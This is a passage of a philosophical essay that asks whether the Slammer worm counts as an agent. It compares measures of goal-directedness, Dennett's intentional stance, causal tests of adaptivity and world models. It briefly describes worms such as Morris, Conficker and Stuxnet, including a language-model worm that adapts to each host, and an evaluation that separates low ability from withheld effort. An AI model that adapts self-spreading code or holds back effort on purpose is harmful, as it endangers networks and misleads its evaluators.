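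Now suppose that the options are the 4.3 billion addresses. Let v be the share of addresses that belong to clean vulnerable hosts, which was at most about 0.0000175, and let q be the share of the copy's packets that reach one of them. The score in bits works out at

q log₂(q/v) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − v))

If the copy chooses addresses at random, q equals v and the score is zero. Slammer's addresses were not truly random, but they were unrelated to where the vulnerable hosts were, so on average q was close to v and the score was about zero. A program that sent every packet to an uninfected vulnerable host would have q = 1 and score at least 15.8 bits.

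The worm does the same thing in both calculations, so the score depends on how one describes its choice. The "send or stay silent" description is very generous, since by the same method a flame scores one bit if its options are to heat the nearby fuel or not and the utility is the amount of fuel burnt. Slammer also scores one bit for many other utilities, such as the amount of traffic on the network. It even scores one bit for the number of clean hosts, because the method gives the worst policy the same score as the best. Once every vulnerable host is infected, sending no longer changes the number of infected hosts, so the score drops to zero although the copy behaves as before.

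Staying silent can't be ruled out as an option just because nothing in Slammer's code provides for it. The code doesn't allow the copy to pick a different address either, so if only what the code permits counted as an option, each decision would have exactly one option and the score would be log 1, which is zero. That standard is too strict, because a chess program without random numbers would also score zero on every move.

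A better reply is to compare the system with the best policy that ignores all its information, rather than with random guessing. For Slammer, "always send" is such a policy, so the worm scores zero under either description, as does the flame. The mouse still scores a full bit because no fixed direction finds the cheese more than half the time. A bacterium keeps part of its score if its turns depend on the sugar concentration. But this test also requires the behaviour to depend on what the system detects, so it no longer measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour.

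*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses another baseline, the performance a system could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A system that does as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0. This distinguishes lack of ability from lack of effort, but it doesn't help with Slammer's choice of addresses. That choice would have to score both 0 and 1, because a copy can't detect vulnerable hosts and choosing at random is about the best it can do.

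### Goals that fit any behaviour

So far the goal has been to infect hosts, but one can also choose a goal that fits the worm's behaviour exactly. Suppose Slammer's goal is to send its nth packet to whatever address the rule gives for n. Each copy then follows the only optimal policy for this goal, and it scores the full 32 bits per packet even when the options are addresses. In the same way, one could give a clock the goal of moving its hands exactly as it does, and a falling stone the goal of following the path it takes.

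This problem is general. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy in at least one environment that includes a condition for success. Slammer's policy is deterministic once it has its starting values, so it looks perfectly rational for some goal and environment. If any goal is allowed, the intentional stance excludes no deterministic system.

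MacDermott and colleagues can avoid this by restricting the goal to states of the world and leaving out the system's own actions. This excludes the goal of sending packets to certain addresses, but a packet also changes the machine that receives it, so the same goal can be restated as one about the world. Slammer's goal could then be for those machines to receive packets in that order.

They also mention penalizing complicated goals, which deals better with the disguised goal. A goal that specifies which machines Slammer should reach, and in what order, has to include the address rule, so it takes at least as long to describe as the mechanism. The goal of infecting as many hosts as possible is simple, so the penalty doesn't affect it, and it still scores one bit if the choice is between sending and silence.

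Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, restrict goals to sparse ones, which give a reward in only a few situations. To collect a rare reward, a system usually has to take distant consequences into account. A policy's score is the chance of getting it by picking a sparse goal at random and solving for it, divided by the chance of getting it in some less demanding way, such as picking a policy at random. In artificial environments with ten states, the policies that scored highest tended to keep more future states within reach and to avoid actions that left them in the same state.

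A goal made to fit Slammer's behaviour rewards every packet the worm sends, so it isn't sparse. But a reward given only once 90 percent of vulnerable hosts carry a copy is sparse, and sending packets constantly is a good way to get it. Requiring goals to be sparse therefore rules out the trivial ones but doesn't settle which options the worm has.

### The case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it.

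Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weaker than this conclusion. They take the cheese away from MacDermott and colleagues' mouse and argue that random wandering then looks the same as pursuing cheese. They also replace the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse reaches whichever way it goes. But if every policy yields the same utility, the only maximum entropy policy is random choice, and the score is zero. That seems right, and Slammer gets the same score once no clean hosts remain. In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard accept the zero for the missing cheese but object that it doesn't prove the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues also say that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean it is absent.

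The objection about the precision of goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour on the grid fits all of these. Changing the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for other food, can separate some of these goals, but new distinctions are always possible. Slammer's behaviour likewise fits the goal of infecting hosts, of filling the network with traffic, or of grounding aircraft. Changing the situation helps less with Slammer, because a copy of the worm would keep sending packets regardless of the change.

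Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure treats one system as the agent and everything else as its surroundings. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each may need to predict what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. The problem hardly affects Slammer, because its copies didn't respond to one another, but it could affect the Xerox worm, whose segments did.

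They argue that looking inside the system does not easily solve the problem, because very different internal processes can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train other programs to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Those programs did no better than chance. The experiment is only indirect evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used the internal signals of running language models and tried to distinguish sparse from dense training rather than one task from another.

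The two scores for Slammer support Rajcic and Søgaard's main point, since only the modelling changed between them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) likewise holds that a system can count as an agent under one choice of causal variables but not under another. Yet MacDermott and colleagues already acknowledge that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables and reflects the evidence those variables provide. Once the options and the utility are fixed, everyone who does the calculation gets the same number. The remaining dispute is whether there is any reason besides the modeller's taste to prefer one choice over another.

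### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers an earlier form of this criticism, the view that the patterns people see when they ascribe beliefs are only in the eyes of the beholders. He attributes this view to the philosopher Richard Rorty. His reply starts with a picture of 900 dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, apart from some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. The stripes would therefore still be there even if an observer with different senses missed them.

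He extends this to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer from about 10^13 of these cells. One observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell over hundreds of thousands of steps. Another could ask what a good chess player would do. The second observer would sometimes be wrong but would do far less work, and this method would succeed only because the cells really do follow the pattern of a chess player.

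Dennett accepts part of what Rajcic and Søgaard later argued. Two people may interpret someone's behaviour differently, disagree about what she will do in a crucial case, and both be right often enough to make money betting on her. He thinks there may be no further fact about which interpretation is correct, in which case the observer can choose between them. But that choice doesn't affect which bets win. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, and Dennett says that people have got rich by selling those patterns but never by betting on them.

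Betting is a useful test for the worm too. Someone who ascribes to a copy of Slammer the goal of infecting vulnerable machines can't win bets about which address it will send to next. They can win bets that it will keep sending packets, but so can anyone who knows that it always does. In this case, they identify no pattern by ascribing the goal that they would miss with the mechanical description.

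The intentional stance does somewhat better with the whole population. An administrator who thinks the worm wants to spread will correctly expect it to reinfect machines that she restarts without fixing the flaw, but she may also wrongly expect it to leave infected machines alone. The mechanical description, "every copy keeps sending packets to scattered addresses", is about as short as "the worm wants to spread", and it leads to the correct prediction without the false one. As with the thermostat, both descriptions are simple, but here the mechanical one is clearly better.

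The length of a description can't be the whole test, however, because the chess program would then count as a device once the record of its games was long enough. Suppose its code takes up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, and uses no random numbers. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out about 90 percent of the legal moves. In a typical position with 35 legal moves, that leaves three or four, so specifying each move takes about 1.8 more bits. The code determines every move, so it needs no additional bits. After about 440,000 moves, the code would be a shorter complete description of the games than the goal with its list of corrections.

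Orseau and colleagues face the same difficulty. If hypotheses are penalized only for length, the device hypotheses include programs that compute the best action for a goal, so describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. They therefore consider a prior that also penalizes devices for computing time. But agent hypotheses are not penalized for the time needed to find the best action, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the number of bits counted for each goal.

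Dennett treats this as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. Predictions from the physical stance are the most reliable and those from the intentional stance the least, but the more reliable stances usually require too much calculation to be practical. On this view, whether the chess program counts as an agent depends partly on who is predicting its moves, and a predictor with unlimited computing power would have less reason to call it one. Whether Slammer counts as an agent depends much less on the predictor, because the worm's rule takes only a few steps of arithmetic to apply.

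## Adaptivity to changed consequences

MacDermott and colleagues calculate goal-directedness from a system's actual behaviour. They see this as the main drawback of their measure, because a score from one set of conditions may not hold in others. Two systems can behave the same way while their usual actions work, even if only one of them would act differently if those actions stopped working. That system is adaptive, meaning it can change its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change. Slammer plainly lacks this capacity. It is less clear whether every agent has it, or whether only agents do, partly because people use "adaptive" for several different abilities.

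### Reacting, learning and evolving

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools. Its output changes, but its policy, the rule that links temperatures to switching, stays the same, so it reacts without learning. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will press it less once the food stops coming. The rat now responds differently to the same lever, so its policy has changed within its lifetime. A population of bacteria can also become resistant to a drug, although no single bacterium learns to resist it. Cells that happen to pump the drug out leave more descendants, so variation and selection change the policy of the lineage.

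Whether a system is reacting or learning depends on what counts as its input. Russell and Norvig's function f assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. If the rat's input at each moment is its whole history, including every unrewarded press, then the rat has followed one fixed rule all along. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* reaches a similar conclusion, drawing on a 1963 paper in which Lotfi Zadeh held that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Any change in output counts as adaptivity in one frame, while in another a system that always gives the same output for the same input is not adaptive.

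We can conveniently treat a policy as a rule for responding to what the system currently detects, so that the policy changes when past outcomes alter the rule. By this convention, the rat learns but the thermostat doesn't. A copy of Slammer doesn't adapt with or without this convention, because it receives no information about the outcomes of its actions.

### Ashby's homeostat and Di Paolo's condition

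The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a mechanical account of learning from consequences in his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). He called a system ultrastable if it has two feedback loops, a faster one that produces ordinary reactions to the surroundings and a slower one that changes those reactions. The slower loop depends on a few essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits if the organism is to survive. It changes the faster loop's settings only when an essential variable leaves its limits, and it keeps changing them, more or less at random, until the variable returns and stays within those limits.

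Ashby built a machine of this type, the homeostat, from four connected units, each with a needle that the other units could push. If a needle strayed too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, so the whole machine had 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection, so that a push that used to bring a needle back now drove it away, the homeostat would run through new settings until it found a stable one. A thermostat has only the faster loop, so it could not recover if someone reversed the effect of its heater.

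Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of Barandiaran's co-authors, wanted adaptivity for a different reason. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), he argues that autopoiesis, or self-production, is not enough to explain why some conditions are better than others for an organism. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, and a cell does so in a thin sugar solution as well as in a rich one. Di Paolo therefore adds adaptivity as a requirement. When an adaptive system is close to the limit of what it can survive, it distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limit from changes that take it further away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. Ashby's homeostat changed its settings only after a needle had gone too far. An organism that waited until it had passed the limits of survival would be dead, so in living things the limits that trigger a change have to lie some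 way inside the fatal ones.

The Xerox worm shows that Di Paolo's requirement differs from adaptivity to changed consequences. When the worm fell from five segments to four, it was closer to extinction, and the remaining segments responded well before the number reached zero. That is roughly the regulation Di Paolo describes, leaving aside whether the worm produced itself. But on the night when the new segments kept crashing, loading a segment no longer had its usual result, and the worm went on loading them because nothing in it could revise its method of correcting its size.

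### A causal definition of agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition starts from Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider.

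They direct this example against Orseau and colleagues, whose comparison of agents and devices considers only actual behaviour and may therefore classify the rock as an agent. They add that the comparison works badly in very simple settings. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, a description of its behaviour is already so short that referring to a goal can't shorten it.

Their main illustration is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

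0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. Either change reverses the two figures, and a mouse that has found out about it should choose left. The mouse must have some way of finding out, for example through repeated trials.

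Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure for experiments. They separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from mechanisms, which fix how each variable depends on others. The mouse's policy is one mechanism and the slipperiness of the ice is another. In simplified notation, let m be the way in which a system's actions lead to outcomes, and let π(m) be the policy it settles on after enough experience of m. There must be some m and m′ for which

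π(m) ≠ π(m′)

As a control, the experimenter disconnects the system's actions from their effects and makes the same change again. Since the actions now have no effect, the policy should stay the same. If the policy changes anyway, the system was not responding to what its actions achieve.

The procedure also helps identify a system's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse goes, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard had objected that behaviour fits many goals equally well. With an adaptive system, the experimenter can test at least some of those goals separately by changing one consequence at a time.

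*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its notion of "functional agency" on this definition but also requires the change in policy to maintain or improve performance toward the objective. A system that responded to every change by adopting a worse policy would not qualify.

### Slammer, a thermostat and a learning program

For a copy of Slammer, the action is sending a packet to an address, and the outcome is whether another machine becomes infected. If administrators repaired every vulnerable machine with an even-numbered address, a system that learned from its results would eventually stop sending packets to those addresses, but the copy would continue. It would continue even if its packets repaired the machines they reached. No change in the consequences alters the copy's policy, so it fails the test before the control is needed.

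A thermostat is a better candidate because it gets readings from the room. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone changes the heater so that it cools. When the room is too cold, the thermostat still switches the heater on, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. If the heater instead lost half its power, the thermostat would keep it on for longer, but it would still be following the same rule. The thermostat therefore isn't an agent on this definition, although Franklin and Graesser accepted it as one.

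The learning program can be very simple. Kenton and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine, which repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a payout. In a two-armed example, the left arm pays out 80 percent of the time and the right 20 percent. The program tries each arm 100 times and then sticks to the one that paid out more often, which will almost certainly be the left. If someone swaps the payouts and restarts the program, it will almost certainly settle on the right. For the control, the experimenter lets a coin toss decide each payout, whichever arm the program chooses. Neither arm then makes payouts more common, so any preference comes from luck or a tie-breaking rule, and the program passes both parts of the test.

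But it passes only if the swap comes early enough. It stops learning after 200 trials, so if someone swaps the payouts after that, it will stay with the worse arm indefinitely. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished policy, which no longer changes.

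The chess program is harder to classify. If the rules changed so that the player who gives checkmate loses, an ordinary program would go on giving checkmate. If someone entered the new rules, the program would search for different moves with otherwise unchanged code, but it is unclear whether entering them would count as informing the program or rewriting it. The difference is usually obvious with people, because we can tell them the new rules.

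A bacterium may also fail this test. The biochemist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food. A cell would therefore probably keep swimming towards a sugar that had stopped nourishing it, though its descendants might change over many generations. If so, the definition excludes bacteria, which most people who discuss minimal agency want to include.

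### Whether the author counts

The thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if they had known that the heater would cool. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent. Slammer fails the test on its own, but by the same argument it passes together with its author, who would presumably have written a different program if this one could not have spread.

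If the test takes into account how a thing was made, it is hard to find an artefact that fails. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer. In a model with three variables (the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether the reading is correct), the blueprint is the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision aimed at correct readings, because people who measured temperature on another scale would have made a different thermometer. Kenton and colleagues find both results reasonable, since what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. But a test that thermometers pass is of little use for separating bacteria from worms.

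In *discovering agents*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors proposes distinguishing inherited agency from that of a "proper agent". A thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, and a spinal reflex from evolution. A proper agent would be agentic in itself, as people are because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The author calls these thoughts half-developed. By this standard, Slammer's agency is at best inherited.

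There is a good reason to accept the distinction when the question is about the worm. In the example of the cooling heater, the thermostat is different only because the designers learn what the heater does and change their design. Kenton and colleagues include the creation process because they want to detect goal-directed behaviour, and the history of a finished policy is relevant to that. Knowing what a policy was trained to achieve helps predict how it is likely to behave, even if the policy can no longer change.

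Another objection is that the test needs someone to decide what the policy is. MacDermott and colleagues complain that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can appear with or without mechanisms, and the test finds an agent in one version but not the other. For example, a self-driving car can detect a wet road, but the wet road also changes what braking does. So a fixed rule to brake earlier on wet roads could count as a reaction to an input or as a response to changed consequences.

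In the forum discussion, the paper's author answers that repeated trials provide a natural division. With the bandit, whatever carries over from earlier rounds into the next choice belongs to the policy. This also works for a single copy of Slammer, since each packet is a trial and nothing carries over from its result. It is less clear how to apply the division to the whole population of copies. Successful packets create more copies, so the population sends more packets. If its total sending rate counts as its "policy", then the population adapts, but so does a forest fire that reaches drier wood. Only the number of copies changes, not the rule each copy follows.

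### Worms and programs that change

Other worms and self-copying programs changed what they did more than Slammer did, though not always through anything in the programs themselves.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one of the first worms to spread across the Internet. Each copy checked whether another was already running on the same host, and if so, one of the two usually stopped. About one time in seven, a copy kept running regardless, so extra copies accumulated and many hosts became too slow to use. A copy of the Morris worm therefore responded to a condition that affected the spread, which Slammer never did. But like the thermostat, it reacted by a fixed rule and didn't adapt. The rule stayed the same when the extra copies began to disable the hosts they all depended on.

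Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, did change after its release. Its copies regularly looked for updates from its authors at a list of Internet addresses that changed every day. When defenders began to take control of those addresses in advance, the authors produced a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250. This was a response to changed consequences, since the old way of reaching the authors had stopped working. But the authors did the adapting, and a running copy merely accepted what they sent, much as a thermostat accepts a new setting. Conficker's copies and authors together form an adaptive system for the same reason that Slammer and its author do, although Conficker's creation process continued after its release.

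In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray created around 1990, programs changed without an author rewriting them. *Imitation of Life* (Sperl, 2011) describes it as a virtual system in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time and memory, so it has replication, mutation and selection. Ray began with a program of 80 instructions. Shorter programs soon appeared that had lost the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites did well while there were plenty of neighbours to exploit, and programs that resisted them later spread. Which programs spread depended on which others were present, and the mix changed accordingly.

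Tierra's programs are not worms, because they copy themselves within one simulated computer. But they vary, which gives selection something to work on, and Slammer's lineage lacked that variation. An individual Tierra program doesn't revise its own code in response to failure, so it fails the causal test as the Morris worm does. The lineage arguably passes. If different behaviour led to more copies, different programs would become common, and if behaviour made no difference to copying, selection would not favour any program. But calling the lineage an agent means calling evolution by natural selection an agent too, which is what the forum remark about reflexes amounts to. People who doubt that a scattered population can be an individual will find this no easier to accept than the claim that Slammer's population is one.

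*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) demonstrates a worm that uses a language model to adapt its behaviour to each host. A worm can therefore pass the causal test, so being a worm does not rule out being an agent. If we count this worm's whole history as input, we can still call its policy fixed, but the same is true of the rat's. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly distinguishes processes, whose behaviour is mainly determined by code specified in advance, from agents, which generate and revise courses of action while they run. By that standard, Slammer is a process and the language-model worm is an agent.

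### Fixed policies and the lookup table

The ability to learn matters even for an agent that already does the best possible thing in every situation it meets, and so has nothing to learn yet, because the consequences of its actions may change. Two mice might always run towards the cheese, one because it has learned to and the other because it is built that way. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both the full score of one bit, whether or not they could do anything else. If the cheese began to give electric shocks, only the mouse that can learn would stop.

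Kenton and colleagues would say that the reward never moved the built-in mouse, just as the flow of water never moved the rock. But the comparison is poor, because the mouse goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, while the rock does the same thing whatever happens. A definition can exclude rocks and Slammer by requiring only that behaviour depend on what the system detects. Requiring adaptivity as well excludes thermostats, the built-in mouse and probably bacteria, so that requirement needs a separate defence.

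A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block makes the requirement harder to state. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who make a table of every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a set time. Their machine finds a conversation that begins with what both sides have typed so far and prints the next line. It would seem intelligent to anyone who talked to it, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster. He was arguing against the view that intelligence depends only on behaviour, but one can build a similar table for adaptivity.

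Take the bandit program and suppose it plays 100 rounds. Each round ends with or without a payout, so the table needs one row for the first choice, two for the second, four for the third and so on:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1

Suppose someone writes a table of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, each listing which of two arms a learning program would choose after a particular sequence of payouts. The program needs to store only four numbers, the tries and payouts for each arm, although systems that adapt to many kinds of change may also need an internal model of causes, as *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) argues. If someone swaps the payouts, the table switches arms exactly when the program would. The table never changes, because it already contains the rows for a world where the right-hand arm is better.

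The table passes the causal test if a policy is a rule about what the system currently detects, because the machine's place in the table works as a memory and so that rule can change. It fails if the policy is the whole table, which never changes. Counting the table as adaptive means attributing adaptivity to the kind of machine that Block said has the intelligence of a toaster. Excluding it means that two systems can behave identically in every possible situation although only one of them adapts. The table may inherit its adaptivity from whoever filled in the rows in advance, but someone also wrote the learning program in advance. The difference is that the program's author never had to consider each sequence of payouts separately, whereas the table has an answer only where its author provided one. The program could therefore continue into a hundred-and-first round, for which the table has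 no entry.

### A filter that tunes itself

If adaptivity were enough for agency, some very modest devices would be agents. In a hands-free telephone, the microphone picks up an echo of the sound from the loudspeaker, and a filter subtracts its own estimate of that echo. In the simplest version, x is the signal going to the loudspeaker, hx is the echo and wx is the filter's estimate. The sound that remains is

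e = hx − kwx

where k is the strength of the subtraction, normally 1. The filter then adjusts its weight w by the rule

w ← w + μex

where μ is a small positive number. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a rule of this kind in 1960. Real filters use many weights at once to deal with delays.

The weight settles at h/k, where the echo disappears. If someone halves k, each unit of output has half its former effect and the weight doubles to compensate, which looks like a change of policy in response to changed consequences. If k becomes −1, the filter adds its estimate to the echo instead of subtracting it, and the weight moves further and further from the value that would cancel the echo. The policy changes here too, so the requirement in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that changes maintain or improve performance is useful for excluding this case. The filter also fails the control, because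 when k is zero its output affects nothing, yet the weight keeps growing at a rate that depends on the echo.

A slightly different filter avoids both problems. It changes its weight a little and measures the remaining sound. If the sound gets quieter, the filter keeps changing the weight in the same direction. If the sound gets louder, the filter changes the weight the other way. If the sound stays the same, as it does when the output has no effect, the filter leaves the weight alone. It recovers when someone reverses the subtraction, whereas a thermostat could not recover from a reversed heater. The filter therefore passes both parts of the causal test with a few lines of code and one adjustable number.

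Few people would call the filter an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson offer one description of what it lacks. They argue that for open-ended agency, the variables themselves and what the system can measure must be able to change, not just the values within a fixed set of dependencies. The filter only ever adjusts one weight in response to one measurement. But this is a condition on open-ended agency, which they distinguish from agency as such, and the bandit program fails it too.

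Anyone who treats the causal test as sufficient has to count the telephone filter as an agent. Requiring a "proper agent" doesn't exclude the filter, because it adapts without being redesigned. On the forum, the paper's author doubts that an ant fighting for its queen is quite a proper agent, and by that standard the filter has a better claim to agency than the ant.

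## Modelling the world

The telephone filter finds a better weight by trying one and measuring what happens, whereas a person planning a journey can compare two roads without driving down either. Unlike the filter, the planner has what is usually called a world model, an internal structure that encodes how the surroundings respond to actions and that the system uses to choose among them. Some theorists make this kind of foresight part of agency. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires an agent's decisions to follow from its understanding of the world.

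Many researchers use the term "world model" more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions learned simulators and generative video models, and adds that people can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a world model. In that last sense, Slammer might have a world model just because its policy works.

### Information that fits the hosts

Slammer's code does reflect a fact about its surroundings. Its packet took over a machine only because Microsoft's database software had a particular flaw, so someone could work out the flaw by studying the packet, much as a locksmith can learn about a lock from its key.

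Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, ask when such a fit matters to the system itself. Ordinary information theory measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another, whether or not the correlation is of any use. They define semantic information as the part of this correlation that a system needs in order to go on existing. To find it, they compare what actually happens with what would happen if someone scrambled the correlation. Let p(x, y) be the joint probability of the system's state x and the environment's state y at the start. Scrambling replaces it with p(x)p(y), so each state remains as common as before but x no longer reveals anything about y. The value of the information is

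ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

where V is the system's viability after some chosen period.

A rock moved to another field crumbles about as slowly as before, and a hurricane moved to a different patch of warm ocean does about as well an hour later. But a bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to die within the year if it is moved to another forest. Information can also have negative value. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would do better if that information were scrambled.

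To count the bits, Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the most thorough scrambling that leaves viability unchanged. Suppose food is in one of two places, and an animal starts with one bit of information about where the food is and 1,000 bits about irrelevant things. Scrambling the 1,000 bits doesn't affect the animal's viability, so it has one bit of semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't discuss worms, but their method can be applied to a simplified case. In this case, there are two equally common kinds of network, each with its own flaw, and every worm starts in a network whose flaw it can exploit. Viability here is the chance that the worm has spread to further hosts after ten minutes. They mainly measure viability by how predictable the system's state is, but a worm that never spreads is perfectly predictable too. If someone reassigns the worms to networks at random, half of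 them land in the wrong kind, and viability drops from nearly 1 to about ½. The code therefore carries one bit of semantic information, and it would carry ten bits if there were 1,024 equally common flaws.

This information belongs to the lineage. A single copy keeps running whether or not other machines are vulnerable, so rearranging them does not affect its survival. The amount of information also depends on which networks are compared. If they all had the same flaw, the worm's code would contain no information about which network it was in, and the measure would be zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept this kind of dependence. They define their measures relative to a starting distribution, a timescale and a boundary between system and environment, though they also discuss choosing these to maximise the semantic information.

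Slammer does worse on what they call observed semantic information, which a system acquires while it runs. It is measured by scrambling the information that flows into the system from its environment. This would make a bacterium that swims towards food lose its way. A copy of Slammer takes in only its host's timer reading, and an unrelated random number would work just as well.

The worm's population came to match its surroundings in detail, because the infected machines were the vulnerable ones. Specifying which 75,000 of 4.3 billion addresses were infected takes about 1.3 million bits. But if someone moved the running copies to random computers, the copies would keep sending packets and soon reach the vulnerable machines again. Nearly all of that information is therefore irrelevant to the worm's persistence.

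### Carrying information and using it

The semantic information in Slammer's code helps it spread, but no part of the worm compares actions by predicting their results. Altering the stored information can show whether a program uses it to make such comparisons. If someone changed the bytes that fit the flaw and the rest of the worm still ran, it would send the altered packets to the same addresses in the same order, and the packets would fail to infect the machines there. A chess program with an altered record of how knights move would choose different moves that made sense under the altered rule, because it chooses by working out what position each move would lead to.

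*Robust agents learn causal world models* describes a similar experiment from 2022, in which Li and colleagues studied a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in the network's internal signals. When they altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for boards unlike any in its training. The network was predicting moves rather than trying to win, but the experiment shows that researchers can test whether a network uses a representation, as well as whether the representation correlates with the board.

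The Stuxnet worm is an intermediate case. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to tens of thousands of Windows computers. It interfered with industrial equipment only where it found certain controllers and motor drives in a particular configuration, which analysts have matched to an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

Stuxnet used stored information to choose between two courses of action, which Slammer never did. With a different description of its target, it would have left the plant alone and interfered at whatever site matched. But the description covered only what the target looked like, not how the machinery would respond, and the worm did not predict the effects of interfering before it did so. If the same configuration had driven harmless fans, Stuxnet would have changed their speed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *General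 agents contain world models*. They use "world model" only for something that predicts what actions lead to, not for a representation of the current state alone.

While Stuxnet changed the motors' speed, it showed the plant's operators readings recorded during normal running. Replaying these readings would be pointless unless operators tend to intervene when readings look wrong. The worm's designers evidently expected operators to do so, but the worm carried out their plan without comparing it with any other.

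Stuxnet's check of its target scores low on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure. If someone had shuffled the target descriptions among copies of the worm, the copies would have kept spreading, and only the sabotage would have failed. One could argue that the check helped the worm persist by keeping it from causing suspicious breakdowns elsewhere. Unless that is right, the part of the worm that held the most information about the world served its makers' purpose and contributed almost nothing to the worm's persistence.

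### The good regulator theorem

If a system needed a model to succeed, we could infer from its success that it has one. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". John Wentworth (2021) explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that they proved something much weaker.

Let S be the state of a system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome, which S and R together determine. A regulator is good in Conant and Ashby's sense if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that the outcome is as predictable as possible. Suppose a room has four equally likely states. In three of them the regulator always makes the room warm, and in the fourth it tosses a coin between warm and cold. The outcome then has an entropy of 0.54 bits. The regulator could reduce the entropy to zero by choosing warm in the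 fourth state too.

In general, a regulator that sometimes produces different outcomes from the same state can do better by always producing whichever is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. It might still vary between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby treat this variation as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator's response is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), which is what they mean by calling the regulator a model of the system.

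That is a very weak sense of "model" because, as Richens and colleagues point out, h could assign the same response to every state. If the outcome is whether 90 percent of vulnerable machines carry a copy of Slammer after ten minutes, the worm makes this almost certain by always sending packets. It is therefore a good regulator, and its constant rule counts as a model of the network. A worm that never sent anything would be an equally good regulator, because the opposite outcome would be certain.

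The proof also assumes that the regulator can see the system's state perfectly. Wentworth first gives the regulator only partial information, X, and replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated P(S | X), the probability of each state given X, and chose its response from that alone, though it may not actually do so.

His stronger version adds a memory. The regulator receives X, stores something about it in a memory M, and later receives further information Y before it acts. It can consult M and Y at that point, but not X. Wentworth shows that M must be equivalent to P(S | X) under four conditions:

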